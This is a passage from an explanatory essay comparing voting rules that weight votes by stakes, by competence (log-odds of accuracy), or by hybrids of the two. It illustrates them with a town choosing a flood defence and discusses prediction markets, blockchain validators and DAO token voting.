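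### Why stakes drop out of one formula and expertise out of the other

In a common-interest decision, the stakes determine how much the group wins or loses, but a voting rule can change only the probability of winning, which depends on the voters' accuracy.

The residents should therefore want the engineers to have more votes. Weighting votes by stakes gives residents more votes but makes the group more likely to decide against their interests. A resident's expected benefit is 4 × 0.296, or about 1.2, with stake weights, compared with about 3.4 with log-odds weights.

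When interests diverge and everyone knows their own, an engineer's vote reflects only which flood defence suits him, however well he understands the river. Giving it extra weight doesn't make anyone else's vote better informed. Under log-odds weights, he gets his way 75% of the time, while a resident with four times as much at stake gets hers 62.5% of the time.

Expertise matters again in the third version because knowing hydrology helps people work out what is good for them. But it affects the weights only through *q*, and an expert on rivers doesn't necessarily have a high *q*, because he might misjudge how much he would miss the view.

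### When competence and stakes rise together

Suppose we swap the accuracies. The residents have lived beside the river for decades and are right with probability 0.9, while the engineers are newcomers who are right with probability 0.6. A resident's log-odds weight is now 2.20 and an engineer's is 0.41, so any two residents outweigh everyone else combined. The same is true under stake weights, so the two rules choose the same defence for all 32 patterns of votes.

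| Situation | Log-odds or stake weights | Simple majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common interest | 13.22 | 12.40 |
| Divergent interests, known perfectly | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| Divergent interests, known with accuracy 0.6 and 0.9 | 4.8 | 3.75 |

The town no longer has to decide whether its members' interests coincide, because the same unequal rule is best either way.

A positive correlation between stakes and accuracy isn't enough to make the two rules agree. If the residents' accuracy is only 0.65 and the engineers' is 0.6, their log-odds weights are 0.62 and 0.41. Two residents then have a combined weight of 1.24, less than the 1.43 held by the third resident and the engineers, so log-odds weighting gives the same result as simple majority. Under stake weights, the two residents still win. With the engineers' accuracy at 0.6, the rules agree only if the residents' accuracy is above about 0.69.

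Shapley and Grofman observe that very different accuracy weights can define the same winning coalitions. Likewise, the two rules agree whenever their weights define the same winning coalitions. This is guaranteed in any group if stakes are exactly proportional to the log-odds of being correct. If the engineers' accuracy is 0.6, the residents' accuracy would have to be about 0.84 to meet that condition.

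Educating the residents is a harder way to make the two rules agree if the engineers' accuracy stays at 0.9. The residents' accuracy would have to exceed 0.988 before two of them should outvote both engineers and the third resident. If it is between 0.81 and 0.988, the log-odds rule is the same as simple majority.

### Do high stakes make people better informed?

Several familiar decisions look more like the swapped example than the original one. Azrieli notes that when a university department votes on a job candidate, colleagues in the candidate's field have more to gain or lose than the others. They can probably also judge the candidate's research better. He also mentions citizens who live abroad and have less at stake in elections at home. Many of them presumably follow those elections less closely. Ancient Rome gave more voting power to older and wealthier citizens, and Azrieli reports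 that Cicero justified this by saying they were more experienced and had more to lose, which assumes that experience and stakes go together.

Competence and stakes might go together partly because people with more to lose have more reason to study the question. But their incentive also depends on how likely their vote is to decide the outcome. Suppose interests diverge and a resident with a stake of 4 could raise her own-interest accuracy from 0.6 to 0.7. The improvement is worth 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8 to her if her vote decides the outcome, and nothing otherwise. With five equal votes and the others equally likely to vote either way, her vote decides 37.5% of the time, so studying is worth 0.3. With 10,001 voters, it decides about 0.8% of the time, so studying is worth about 0.006. She would need a stake about 47 times as large to have the same incentive as in the small group.

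*Signaling Sophistication* recounts the economist Anthony Downs's 1957 argument that voters have strong incentives to leave it to others to gather costly information. Triossi (2008) models an election in which voters agree on what makes a candidate better but differ in how costly it is for them to learn who is better. A non-negligible fraction of a large electorate becomes informed, but the number of informed voters and the quality of their information fall so fast that the election fails to pool what people could have learned.

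Voting weights also change these incentives. In the five-person group with divergent interests, a resident's vote decides the outcome half the time under stake weights and a quarter of the time under log-odds weights. Log-odds weights therefore give residents, who have the most at stake, less reason to learn. This could help preserve the ignorance that justified giving their votes less weight.

Elections in Norway provide some evidence that people are more likely to vote when more is at stake. Andersen, Fiva and Natvik (2010), in *Voting when the Stakes are High*, used the fact that some municipalities receive large revenues from taxing hydropower, mainly because of their geography. These municipalities have more to spend on things like local roads, cultural activities and support for industry, so more depends on who wins. Norway holds municipal and regional elections at the same time with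 the same eligible voters, so the researchers could compare turnout in the two within each municipality. Going from no hydropower revenue to the highest level raised municipal turnout, relative to regional turnout, by about 6 percentage points.

The response is small, since it takes a difference of about 9,000 kroner ($1,500) to raise relative turnout by one point. The researchers consider their estimate a lower bound, though, because anyone who comes to vote in one election can easily vote in the other. Turnout also isn't the same as knowledge, but survey evidence suggests that part of the explanation is that people acquire information.

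People may also study more than their narrow incentives imply. In an experiment reported in *Voter Motivation and the Quality of Democratic Choice* (Mechtenberg and Tyran, 2018), participants could make a common-interest decision by voting or leave it to an expert. They collected more information than standard theory predicts, and were more motivated when they had asked to vote than when the experimenters imposed voting on them.

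Whether extra effort makes people more accurate is a separate question. For *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 students in Nairobi reasoning problems with objectively correct answers. Some could earn a standard bonus of $1.30 and others a bonus of $130, more than their typical monthly income. The larger bonus increased the time students spent on the problems by about 40%.

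The larger bonus hardly improved people's answers. In five of the six tasks, error rates under the two bonuses were statistically indistinguishable. Scores improved by about 0.2 standard deviations on the sixth, the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting but wrong intuitive answers. Even with the larger bonus, between 40% and 90% of answers were wrong, depending on the task. A group of 68 economists and students had predicted an average improvement of 25% from it.

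One of the problems asked for the probability that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. The disease affects 1% of the women screened, and the test detects 80% of cases but gives a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women. The correct answer is about 7.8%, but people typically give a much higher number because they neglect how rare the disease is. A resident who judges flood risk from a warning system faces the same kind of problem, and having her house at stake doesn't mean she knows how to apply Bayes' theorem to it.

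Enke and colleagues suggest that people struggle with such problems because they lack conceptual problem-solving skills rather than effort. This explanation fits the flood case well when the question is technical. But the students worked on short problems in a laboratory, whereas a resident has months to ask a hydrologist or find out what happened in another town. Higher stakes probably improve accuracy more when people can look up the answer or get advice than when they have to reason it out alone.

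People with a large stake also have little reason to learn if they have already made up their minds. Larcinese argues in *Information Acquisition, Ideology and Turnout* that information is most valuable to moderately partisan voters. Voters who are indifferent between the candidates get little from voting, and strong partisans expect that news will hardly change their opinion. Similarly, a resident who is sure that the embankment will ruin her has no use for a report on embankments, even though she has more at stake than anyone.

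When stakes do improve people's judgment of their own interests, equal votes already take some account of stakes. Suppose a reform slightly benefits 60% of voters and badly harms the other 40%. If the majority judge their interests correctly 55% of the time and the minority 90% of the time, only about 37% of the votes go to the reform. Stake weights are still needed, because the best weight is *s*(2*q* − 1), which should rise faster than the stake if accuracy rises with it. In the swapped example with imperfect self-knowledge, a resident has four times an engineer's stake but should have sixteen times the weight.

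### Does distance bring accuracy?

The original flood case assumes that the engineers' training makes up for living on high ground. In many decisions, people who live at a distance also lack local knowledge. *Graduate Student Nicholas Otis Interviewed by Chazel Hakim* describes an example from Kenya, where Otis, an economist, and his colleagues gave people small cash payments and varied how they described the money, for example as welfare or as a way for recipients to help their community. They had first asked people similar to the recipients which descriptions would work. Predictions from 25 such people estimated the effects more accurately than pilot studies with a little over a hundred participants.

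Otis built on an experiment by Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope in which people on an online platform repeatedly pressed two keys under different incentives. *Predicting Experimental Results* describes how they tested 18 treatments on nearly 10,000 participants and asked 314 academics to forecast the results. Otis told Hakim that people similar to the participants ranked the treatments very well on average.

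These studies show that people close to a decision can be accurate without being experts, but not that residents would judge hydrology better than engineers. The Kenyan predictions concerned how people like the forecasters would react, which is closer to judging one's own interests than to judging how a river behaves. They were also group averages, which can be accurate even if the individual predictions aren't.

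Individual experts can be less accurate than their reputation suggests. Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, collected forecasts from 863 academic experts about seven large experiments on policies such as providing psychotherapy and encouraging vaccination. Only 65% of individual experts identified the better of two policies. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because sampling error can make an experiment rank two similar policies in the wrong order.

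An engineer predicting water levels has better-tested models than an economist predicting the effects of psychotherapy, so 0.9 could still be right for the flood case. But suppose the engineers' accuracy were also 0.65. In a common-interest decision, log-odds weights would then give an expected total of 6.09 and simple majority would give 6.07, so the town would gain almost nothing by giving the engineers extra votes. If people's interests diverged and they judged their own interests with accuracies of 0.65 and 0.6, stake weights would be best.

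### Equal votes as a hedge

A town that doesn't know which version of the decision it faces can limit its losses by using simple majority. In the original flood case, simple majority falls at most 12.5% short of the best rule, compared with up to 33% for log-odds weights and 65% for stake weights.

Using stake weights when people actually share a common interest is especially harmful because everybody loses if the group is wrong. When interests diverge, some people gain from a bad decision, so the total loss is smaller. The town should therefore be fairly confident that interests diverge before it uses stake weights.

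Suppose the rule must be chosen without knowing whether all five people have a common interest or their interests diverge and each person knows her own. Log-odds weights give the highest expected total benefit if the probability of a common interest is above about 47%, and stake weights do if it is below about 10%. Simple majority is best in between.

Azrieli's published paper gives a more general guarantee, since it analyses unequal information as well as unequal stakes. In a common-interest decision with an odd number of voters, all at least as accurate as a coin toss, simple majority does worst when one person knows the answer for certain and everyone else is guessing. The best rule would let her decide and would always be right. A simple majority of five would be right with probability 0.6875, or 0.3125 less. The corresponding worst case for stakes is that only one person has anything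 at stake, and a simple majority of five gives her the outcome she wants with the same probability. Weighting votes by either competence or stakes can do as badly as a coin toss, for example if log-odds weights give all the power to an expert with no stake.

In larger groups, simple majority's worst case also approaches a coin toss, but such extreme cases are less relevant to most electorates. Shapley and Grofman suggest that simple majority may be close to optimal for accuracy in large groups. Suppose the town has 200 engineers and 300 residents, with the same stakes and accuracies as before. If their errors are independent, all three rules will almost certainly identify a common interest correctly. If interests diverge and each person knows her own, the expected totals are about 56 under stake weights, 50 under simple majority and 23 under log-odds weights. Stake weights are now much safer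 than log-odds weights, the reverse of the result for the five-person group.

This reversal depends heavily on the votes being independent. If one misleading leaflet persuaded all 300 residents to support the wrong defence and the engineers all ignored it, stake weights and simple majority would both choose that defence. Log-odds weights would not, because the engineers would have about 439 units of weight and the residents about 122.

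Another argument for equal votes applies when a group has to use one rule for many decisions. Azrieli points out that a rule that treats everybody alike is optimal if nobody systematically has higher stakes than anyone else. The same reasoning applies to expertise that shifts from person to person as the subject changes. Over a year of decisions about schools, buses and parks, the residents of the flood plain may have no more at stake than the engineers. But if the group decides only about the river, the residents will have more at stake every time, and the argument fails.

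## Can stakes and competence be combined in a single rule?

A single rule can combine stakes and competence, but no one formula for voting weights suits every decision. The rule is to estimate from all the votes how the choice would affect each person, multiply each estimate by that person's stake, and add up the results. This gives log-odds weights when everyone's interests coincide, and weights of *s*(2*q* − 1) when interests are independent. Between these extremes, the best rule may have no fixed weights. Multiplying a person's stake by her log-odds weight, or adding the two, is right only in special cases.

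### A test for hybrid rules

Writing a formula that contains both stakes and accuracy is easier than saying what the formula achieves. Here, a *hybrid rule* counts as coherent if it maximizes a stated objective under stated assumptions. The two pure rules, which weight votes by stakes alone or by competence alone, meet this standard but have different objectives. Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, draws the same contrast between the jury theorem's goal of finding the correct answer to a factual question and his own goal of maximizing social welfare.

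A coherent rule can have an objective that many people would reject, and the total of interests isn't the only possible objective. Sprumont (2018), in *Belief-weighted Nash Aggregation of Savage Preferences*, studies rules for combining preferences between acts with uncertain consequences. Such preferences reflect both what a person wants and what she believes. His rules multiply people's expected utilities, and each person's weight in the product depends on what everybody believes. He derives these rules from axioms, including one that requires the group to prefer one act to another if everybody does. Multiplying all of Cora's utilities by three doesn't change the group's ranking under a product rule, so the group doesn't need the common scale that stake weights require.

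The rest of this section keeps the total of interests as the objective, because both pure rules can be derived from it.

### The general rule

Suppose that everyone has voted. Let *P*ᵢ be the probability, given all the votes, that the embankment is better for person *i*. Building the embankment instead of the basin would benefit her by *s*ᵢ with probability *P*ᵢ and harm her by *s*ᵢ otherwise, so its expected advantage to her is *s*ᵢ(2*P*ᵢ − 1). The town should build the embankment when

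Σ *s*ᵢ(2*P*ᵢ − 1) > 0, summed over everyone.

No other way of using the votes gives a higher expected total, by the same pattern-by-pattern argument as for log-odds weights. This result assumes that the town knows the stakes and that each person's stake is the same whichever option suits her.

In this formula, competence affects only *P*ᵢ. The special cases differ in whose votes are evidence about whom.

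If interests coincide, every vote is evidence about everybody, and *P*ᵢ is the same number *P* for all of them. The sum is then the group's total stake times 2*P* − 1, which is positive whenever *P* is above one half. Dietrich and others showed how to find *P* from the votes, and the answer is the log-odds rule. The stakes affect only the size of the sum and not its sign. (They can still move the quota if one mistake would cost the group more than the other.)

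If interests are independent, only a person's own vote is evidence about her interests. *P*ᵢ is then *q*ᵢ if she votes for the embankment and 1 − *q*ᵢ if she votes for the basin, which gives weights of *s*(2*q* − 1). *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules* (Azrieli and Kim, 2014) contains the closest published result, for two options, independent private values and no payments between people. Among rules that give people no reason to lie, the best for total welfare is a weighted majority rule in which a person's weight is her expected gain when her favourite option wins. This covers fallible voters if the expected gain allows for their mistakes, which makes it *s*(2*q* − 1).

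The general rule also works if some people vote and others, perhaps the experts, report a probability, as Dietrich allows. If interests are independent and an engineer accurately reports an 80% chance that the embankment is better for him, his report counts for 60% of his stake.

### Groups that share an interest

Many decisions fall between the two extremes. The residents might all need the same thing from a flood defence, and so might the engineers, but the two groups' needs might be unrelated. A resident's vote is then evidence of what the other residents need, but not of what the engineers need.

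The formula for this case follows from the general rule, and is a derivation rather than a published theorem. Within a group, let *L* be the sum of the members' log-odds weights, counted as positive for votes for the embankment and negative for votes for the basin. If the embankment was as likely as the basin to suit the group before the vote, and members make mistakes independently, the odds that it suits them are *e*^*L*. Therefore

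2*P* − 1 = (*e*^*L* − 1) / (*e*^*L* + 1) = tanh(*L*/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. A group with total stake *S* contributes *S* · tanh(*L*/2), and the town builds the embankment if the sum of these terms over all groups is positive.

Both earlier rules are special cases. If every group has one member, tanh(*L*/2) is 2*q* − 1 for a vote for the embankment and 1 − 2*q* for a vote for the basin. If one group contains everybody, the sum has only one term, which has the same sign as *L*.

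Suppose three residents have a total stake of 2, and each has an accuracy of 0.6, meaning a 0.6 probability of judging the group's shared interest correctly. Three engineers have a total stake of 1, and each has an accuracy of 0.9. The table shows two votes in which most residents oppose most engineers.

| Vote | Residents' term | Engineers' term | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both groups split 2–1, in opposite directions | 2 × 0.20 = 0.40 | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 | The engineers' majority |
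| Both groups are unanimous, on opposite sides | 2 × 0.54 = 1.09 | 1 × 1.00 = 1.00 | The residents |

In a 2–1 split, two opposing votes cancel out, so the group provides only as much evidence as one of its members. The engineers' evidence is then enough better than the residents' to outweigh their smaller stake. When both groups are unanimous, the engineers are almost certainly right about what suits them, but their term can't exceed their stake of 1. The residents are still fairly uncertain, with odds of about 3.4 to 1, but their stake is twice as large.

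### Why no fixed weights can do this

The six people can have any weights, including unequal weights within a group. Let *R* be the residents' total weight and *E* the engineers'. For the residents to win when both groups are unanimous, *R* must be greater than *E*.

Now consider the 2–1 splits. The dissenters can be any one of the three residents and any one of the three engineers, which makes nine possible votes. In each, the residents' majority leads within its own group by *R* minus twice the dissenter's weight. Averaged over the nine votes, this lead is *R* − 2*R*/3 = *R*/3. Likewise, the engineers' majority leads within its group by *E*/3 on average. The engineers' majority has to win all nine votes, so *E*/3 must be greater than *R*/3, which contradicts the first requirement.

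Changing the quota doesn't help. The rule has to give the same results when the groups swap sides, and any quota that helps the residents when they support the embankment hurts them by the same amount when they support the basin.

The town could still use the best rule by counting each group's votes separately and converting each margin with the tanh formula. To see how much it would lose by using fixed weights instead, suppose that the embankment is equally likely to suit or not suit each group, independently of the other, and that stakes are equal within each group. As before, each person gains or loses her stake.

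| Rule | Expected total |
| --- | --- |
| Best rule, using the group formula | 0.984 |
| Weights of *s*(2*q* − 1) for each person | 0.966 |
| Log-odds weights | 0.944 |
| Simple majority, with a coin toss for ties | 0.936 |
| Stake weights | 0.906 |

The second rule treats people's interests as independent, which is false in this town, but it comes within 2% of the best rule. It errs only when two unanimous groups oppose each other, and then the two options are nearly equally good. No other fixed weights do better if everyone in the same group has the same weight. The impossibility proof therefore matters more for the theory than for this town.

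A general argument also supports fixed weights. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2017) call a voting rule robust if, under every distribution of preferences, at least one person gets the outcome she prefers more than half the time. They prove that a rule is robust if and only if it is a weighted majority rule without ties. The best rule for the six people is not such a rule, so it is not robust. For example, suppose the groups always oppose each other, both are unanimous in a quarter of votes and split 2–1 in the rest, and each member is equally likely to be the dissenter. Under the best rule, a resident gets her way in every unanimous vote and a third of the split ones, while an engineer gets his way in none of the unanimous votes and two thirds of the split ones. All six people therefore get their way exactly half the time, as they would with a coin toss.

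Such a pattern would be very unlikely if the two groups' interests were independent, because the groups would then agree about half the time. Robustness matters most to a group that doesn't trust its assumptions about who shares interests with whom.

### When it is unclear whether interests coincide

The five-person town may not know whether its voters have a common interest or diverging interests that they know perfectly. Of the three rules in the last section, stake weights were best when the probability of a common interest was below 10%, simple majority when it was between 10% and 47%, and log-odds weights when it was above 47%.

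The general rule shows that nothing more complicated would do better. When both engineers oppose all three residents, for example, siding with the engineers gains an average of 14 × 0.92, or about 12.9, if interests coincide, and loses 12 − 2 = 10 if they diverge. This pattern of votes is also slightly less probable if interests coincide (0.027, compared with 0.031 if they diverge). Together, these numbers give the 47% threshold. The same calculation for two engineers and one resident against the other two residents gives the 10% threshold. The three rules agree on every other pattern, so one of them is always the best possible rule. In this town, that rule is one person, one vote when the probability that interests coincide is between 10% and 47%.

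### Multiplying stakes by log-odds

The most natural-looking hybrid weight is probably *s* · ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The unit used to measure stakes doesn't affect the outcome, since changing it multiplies every weight by the same factor. The hybrid reduces to stake weights when everyone is equally accurate and to log-odds weights when everyone has the same stake.

We can see what it does by treating each vote as a belief. A vote for the embankment by someone with accuracy 0.9 corresponds to a 90% belief that the embankment is better, and a vote for the basin by the same person corresponds to a 10% belief that the embankment is better. There are two standard ways to combine these beliefs.

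- A *linear pool* is a weighted average of the probabilities.
- A *logarithmic pool* takes a weighted average of their log-odds and converts the result back into a probability.

If each person's share in the average is proportional to her stake, the linear pool is above one half exactly when the embankment wins under weights of *s*(2*q* − 1), and the logarithmic pool is above one half exactly when it wins under the product weights. The two hybrids therefore differ only in how they average beliefs.

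Suppose an engineer with a stake of 1 and an accuracy of 0.99 votes for the embankment, and a resident with a stake of 4 and an accuracy of 0.7 votes for the basin. Their beliefs are 0.99 and 0.3. The linear pool is (0.99 + 4 × 0.3)/5 ≈ 0.44, which favours the basin. The logarithmic pool is about 0.56, which favours the embankment.

If the engineer's and the resident's interests are independent, the linear pool is right. The embankment has an expected advantage of 0.98 for the engineer and an expected disadvantage of 1.6 for the resident, so the expected loss is larger than the expected gain. The product rule gives the engineer's vote too much weight. If he could never be wrong about his own interests, his product weight would be infinite however little he had at stake, and he could impose a ruinous defence on the whole town to preserve a slightly better view.

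If their interests coincide, the embankment is right with a probability of about 0.98, and the stakes shouldn't matter. The product rule happens to choose the embankment here. But if the resident's stake were 6 instead of 4, her weight would be 5.1 against the engineer's 4.6, and the rule would choose the basin, because it would count her single vote as if six people had independently reached the same conclusion.

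The product rule is right when interests coincide and stakes are equal, and when interests are independent and accuracies are equal. In each case, only accuracy or only stakes can vary. In general, though, the rule's objective has little to do with either theory. The logarithmic pool is the probability that minimizes the stake-weighted sum of its Kullback–Leibler divergences from people's individual beliefs. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The pool is therefore a well-defined compromise between opinions, but not a way of choosing the option that serves people best.

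When interests are independent, the product rule is a good approximation as long as no voter is very accurate. Up to an accuracy of 0.75, the log-odds are within 10% of 2(2*q* − 1), so the product weights are nearly proportional to the best weights.

### Adding stakes and log-odds

An additive hybrid gives each person a weight of *cs* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *c* is an exchange rate between stakes and evidence. Its result depends on the units, as the flood case shows, and this is a more basic problem than the product has.

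| Exchange rate *c* | Equivalent rule |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.32 | Log-odds weights |
| Between 0.32 and 1.99 | Simple majority |
| Above 1.99 | Stake weights |

With *c* = 1 and stakes recorded as 1 and 4, the additive rule gives the same decisions as simple majority. If the town records the same stakes as 10 and 40, the rule gives the same decisions as stake weights, and if the town records them as 0.1 and 0.4, the rule gives the same decisions as log-odds weights, even though nothing about the people or the flood defences has changed.

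The sum also gives weight to votes that deserve none. A resident who votes by flipping a coin would still get a weight of 4*c*. The outside hydrologist has no stake, but his log-odds weight would still count in a decision that depends only on the townspeople's diverging interests.

An additive rule can be approximately right, however, when all the votes together are only weak evidence. Suppose there is a probability λ that everybody's interests coincide, and that otherwise they are independent. If the voters are all only slightly better than a coin toss, each pattern of votes is about equally probable in both cases, so the votes hardly change λ. Also, tanh(*L*/2) is close to *L*/2 when *L* is small. The general rule then gives each person a weight of approximately

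λ*S* · ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + (1 − λ) · *s*(2*q* − 1),

where *S* is the total stake of the whole group. The exchange rate is no longer arbitrary, because it depends on the group's total stake and on how likely interests are to coincide. The second term contains *s*(2*q* − 1) rather than *s* alone, so a coin-flipper gets no weight.

The first term can dominate even when a common interest is unlikely. Suppose 50 engineers with stakes of 1 and 50 residents with stakes of 4 all have an accuracy of 0.51, both about a possible common interest and about their own interests. If λ is 10%, a resident's weight should be only about 10% more than an engineer's, although the resident has four times as much at stake. This is because each vote is evidence about what is good for all hundred people, whose stakes total 250, if their interests coincide, and otherwise only about what is good for the voter, whose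 stake is at most 4.

### How much precision is worth having?

In a large electorate with independent interests, using the wrong weights often does little harm. *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations* (2022) addresses a similar problem for committees that represent groups of different sizes. It finds that, in the limit, expected welfare rises with the "cosine proportionality" of the weights. The cosine of the angle between two lists of weights is 1 if the lists are proportional, and falls as they become less so.

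When many people vote independently and nobody has a large share of the weight, each person's power is roughly proportional to her weight. A rule then achieves a share of the best possible expected total roughly equal to the cosine of the angle between its vector of weights and the vector of best weights, *s*(2*q* − 1).

Suppose a town has 200 engineers and 300 residents with the usual stakes, who judge their own interests with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. The best rule gives everyone equal weight. The product rule achieves about 99% of the best total, stake weights 89% and log-odds weights 79%. An additive rule with *c* = 1 also achieves 99%, but only because that exchange rate happens to suit this town.

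Sometimes a large group can ignore stakes. Pivato points out that a majority chooses the option with the larger total of interests whenever the mean and the median of people's net gains from it have the same sign. They always do if the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. He proves that they very probably will in a large population if everybody's utilities come from the same suitable distribution. But this assumes that nobody is known in advance to have more at stake than anyone else, whereas the town knows who lives on the flood plain.

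### Betting instead of voting

Some existing or proposed systems combine wealth, stakes and accuracy. In *Condorcet Markets*, Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) show that a market can reproduce several of the rules above without anyone estimating accuracy.

In their model, traders buy contracts that pay one unit if a particular answer is correct. Each trader starts with one unit of money and a belief based on a private signal of known accuracy. The group chooses the answer whose contract has the higher price. If the traders care only about their expected winnings, each spends all their money on the contract that looks underpriced, and the market makes the same choice as simple majority voting.

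Suppose instead that the traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy known as Kelly betting. If the embankment's contract costs *x*, a trader who believes that the embankment is correct with probability *b* > *x* invests the fraction (*b* − *x*)/(1 − *x*) of her money. At a price of 0.5, a trader who is 90% sure invests 80% of her money and a trader who is 60% sure invests 20%. The equilibrium price is the average belief, so the market's choice matches a weighted majority rule with weights proportional to 2*p* − 1.

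In one of their examples, five traders have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and only the first and last have signals favouring option A. Simple majority selects B. The average belief in A is 0.52, so the Kelly market selects A, as log-odds weights would. In another example, a trader with accuracy 0.8 disagrees with three traders who have accuracy 0.6. The average belief is exactly 0.5, so the Kelly market is tied. Log-odds weights favour the single trader, because her odds of 4 to 1 exceed the other three's combined odds of about 3.4 to 1.

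The traders are betting on one fact, so log-odds weights would be optimal, but the Kelly market gives its best-informed traders less influence than those weights would. Airiau and colleagues correct this with a tax on payouts. As the tax rises, all traders bet less, but the ratios between their bets approach the ratios between their log-odds. In the limit, the market makes the same decisions as a vote with log-odds weights.

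Stakes play no part in this, because all traders start with the same amount. If they started with different amounts, the market-clearing price would be the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth. If a town gave each person tokens in proportion to her stake, the price would therefore be the stake-weighted linear pool. The town would then get the weights *s*(2*q* − 1) without knowing anybody's *q*.

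However, someone has to settle the bets. A contract can pay out if the embankment holds back more water, but that is a common question, on which stakes shouldn't affect the weights. When interests diverge, what matters is whether the embankment is better for Ada, for Ben and so on, and no single contract can pay out on all of these facts. The market therefore produces the right formula for independent interests only when the question is a common one, and the formula isn't needed there.

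The result for the taxed market also requires that traders ignore their own effect on the price and all have the same unusual utility function. In *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, Strnad (2025) suggests that AI agents could be designed to behave this way, but calls building such a system an exercise in imagination for now.

### Deposits and track records

A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain by adding blocks of transactions. In a *proof-of-stake* system, participants called validators lock up a deposit, and the system uses these deposits to choose who votes on whether the next block is valid. The deposit is called a stake, but it is a sum of money rather than a measure of how much a decision affects someone's interests.

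Leonardos, Reijsbergen and Piliouras (2019), in *Weighted Voting on the Blockchain*, propose adding competence to such a system. Deposits would still determine how often a validator sits on a committee and how much it earns, but each committee vote would have a log-odds weight based on the validator's past votes. For five validators with the accuracies of the flood case, the usual two-thirds majority rule approves a valid block with probability 0.56. Log-odds weights and a quota of one half raise this to the 0.927 seen earlier.

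A validator's average influence over many blocks is roughly its deposit times its log-odds weight, which resembles the product rule. The scheme avoids that rule's mistake because deposits do not affect how votes are counted within a committee. Log-odds weights suit each vote because a block is either valid or not. Leonardos and colleagues keep the deposits partly to protect against attackers who build up a good voting record with very little money committed.

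The scores give validators a strong incentive to be reliable, but they aren't estimates of *p*, so the optimality theorem doesn't apply to the resulting weights. Each correct vote raises a validator's score by a small percentage, and in the simulations each wrong vote lowers it by about twelve times as much. A validator that votes wrongly 5% of the time therefore drifts up to the maximum score, where the published algorithm gives it a weight of about 11.5, although its accuracy of 0.95 justifies only 2.9. A validator that votes wrongly 10% of the time drifts down until the system suspends it, although its accuracy justifies a weight of 2.2.

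The maximum score keeps the weights finite. *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026) also limits individual influence, in a model that weights people by their performance in an assessment. For a common question, such limits guard against bad estimates or concentrated power, and don't follow from the aim of being right as often as possible.

### One token, one vote

Decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs, are run largely by computer code and usually make decisions by majority vote, with one vote per token. People with more tokens generally gain or lose more when the token's price changes, so this is close to weighting votes by financial stakes. Voting rights are often very concentrated. In 17 of the 21 DAOs in a survey Strnad cites, fewer than ten token holders or delegates controlled more than half of the votes.

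Strnad analyses decisions with one correct answer that all voters want to find. In one example, 3,000 people hold one token each and are right with probability 0.525. One large holder, a "whale", has the other 27,000 tokens and is right with probability 0.731. With one vote per token, the whale decides every vote, so the organization is right 73.1% of the time. The log-odds weights are 0.1 for each small holder and 1 for the whale. If the whale votes with only ten of its tokens, voting power is proportional to these weights, and the organization is right 99.7% of the time.

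The whale benefits more than anybody else from giving up this power. Its expected gain is proportional to 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the probability of a correct decision, and 2*P* − 1 rises from 0.46 to 0.99. More generally, Strnad proves that voters with independent judgements can achieve the best possible accuracy by abstaining on part of their holdings. Each voter needs to know only their own accuracy, but they must all agree on how many tokens to cast per unit of log-odds weight.

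Holding back votes can reduce accuracy if the small holders' mistakes are correlated. Suppose all 3,000 follow the same online post. Together they provide no more evidence than one person with an accuracy of 0.525, and the whale should decide alone. If it still casts only ten votes, the organization will be right just 52.5% of the time.

A whale could also lend its votes to independent experts. Strnad gives the example of the venture capital firm a16z, which has delegated many of its tokens to non-profits, startups and university organizations, some of which hold no tokens in the projects concerned. A whale with 40% of the tokens receives 40% of the financial benefit of good decisions, so its stake gives it a reason to choose competent delegates.

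All of this assumes that token holders want the same outcome, which isn't always true. Strnad mentions investors who own competing tokens, so a gain on one can bring a loss on another. Suppose the whale's interests are independent of those of the small holders, who still share one interest among themselves, and everyone's stake is proportional to their tokens. By the group formula, the whale's term is 27,000 × 0.46, or about 12,500. The small holders' term can't exceed their total stake of 3,000, however reliable they are together. The whale should then cast all its votes and decide alone, whereas with a common interest and independent errors it should cast only ten.

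## Should competence and stakes govern the same vote or different stages of a decision?

Separate stages usually work better, if the people who know most are honest and the others listen. Before anyone votes, experts can explain what each option would do, and the final vote can then be weighted by stakes. In the flood case, this does at least as well as the best voting weights, whether or not people's interests coincide. It works less well when the disputed fact is how an option would affect people, because experts and the people affected know different parts of the answer.

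### Why Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse votes for expertise

A town could give its engineers extra votes, or it could give them only a chance to persuade. When interests diverge, Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept only persuasion. Spelled out, their argument is that

- votes are a means of representing people's interests;
- technical knowledge helps an expert judge whether a chosen means will achieve a chosen goal;
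- it doesn't necessarily help him understand other people's interests, or make him want to advance them;
- knowledge by itself therefore gives him no right to represent those interests, and so no claim to extra votes.

They expect experts to have more influence than other people anyway, and don't object. An engineer who explains why embankments fail suddenly may change a resident's mind, but she still casts the vote, so he influences the decision through her voting power. They contrast this with influence that comes from charisma, reputation, manipulation, threats, bribes or membership of a large organized group. In their view, influence beyond a person's stake is legitimate only if it comes from political skill or good reasons and voters have accepted publicly stated reasons after reflection.

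In principle, the town should count illegitimate influence as part of a person's power, so a famous engineer might deserve fewer votes than an unknown one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that nobody could measure this influence. They would ban or counteract it where possible and apply proportionality only to formal power.

Their exception for groups with common interests fits the argument. If the same defence is better for everyone, an engineer who votes for his own good also votes for everyone else's, so it no longer matters whether he understands or cares about the residents' interests.

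The argument does not apply to weighting votes by how accurately people judge their own interests. When interests are independent, weights of *s*(2*q* − 1) give a well-informed resident more votes because her vote is better evidence of what is good for her. A neighbour who judges her own interests badly gets less weight, but nobody else gains a right to speak for her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey need another argument to reject these weights, and they offer one about ranking people in public.

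### A threshold, with trustees below it

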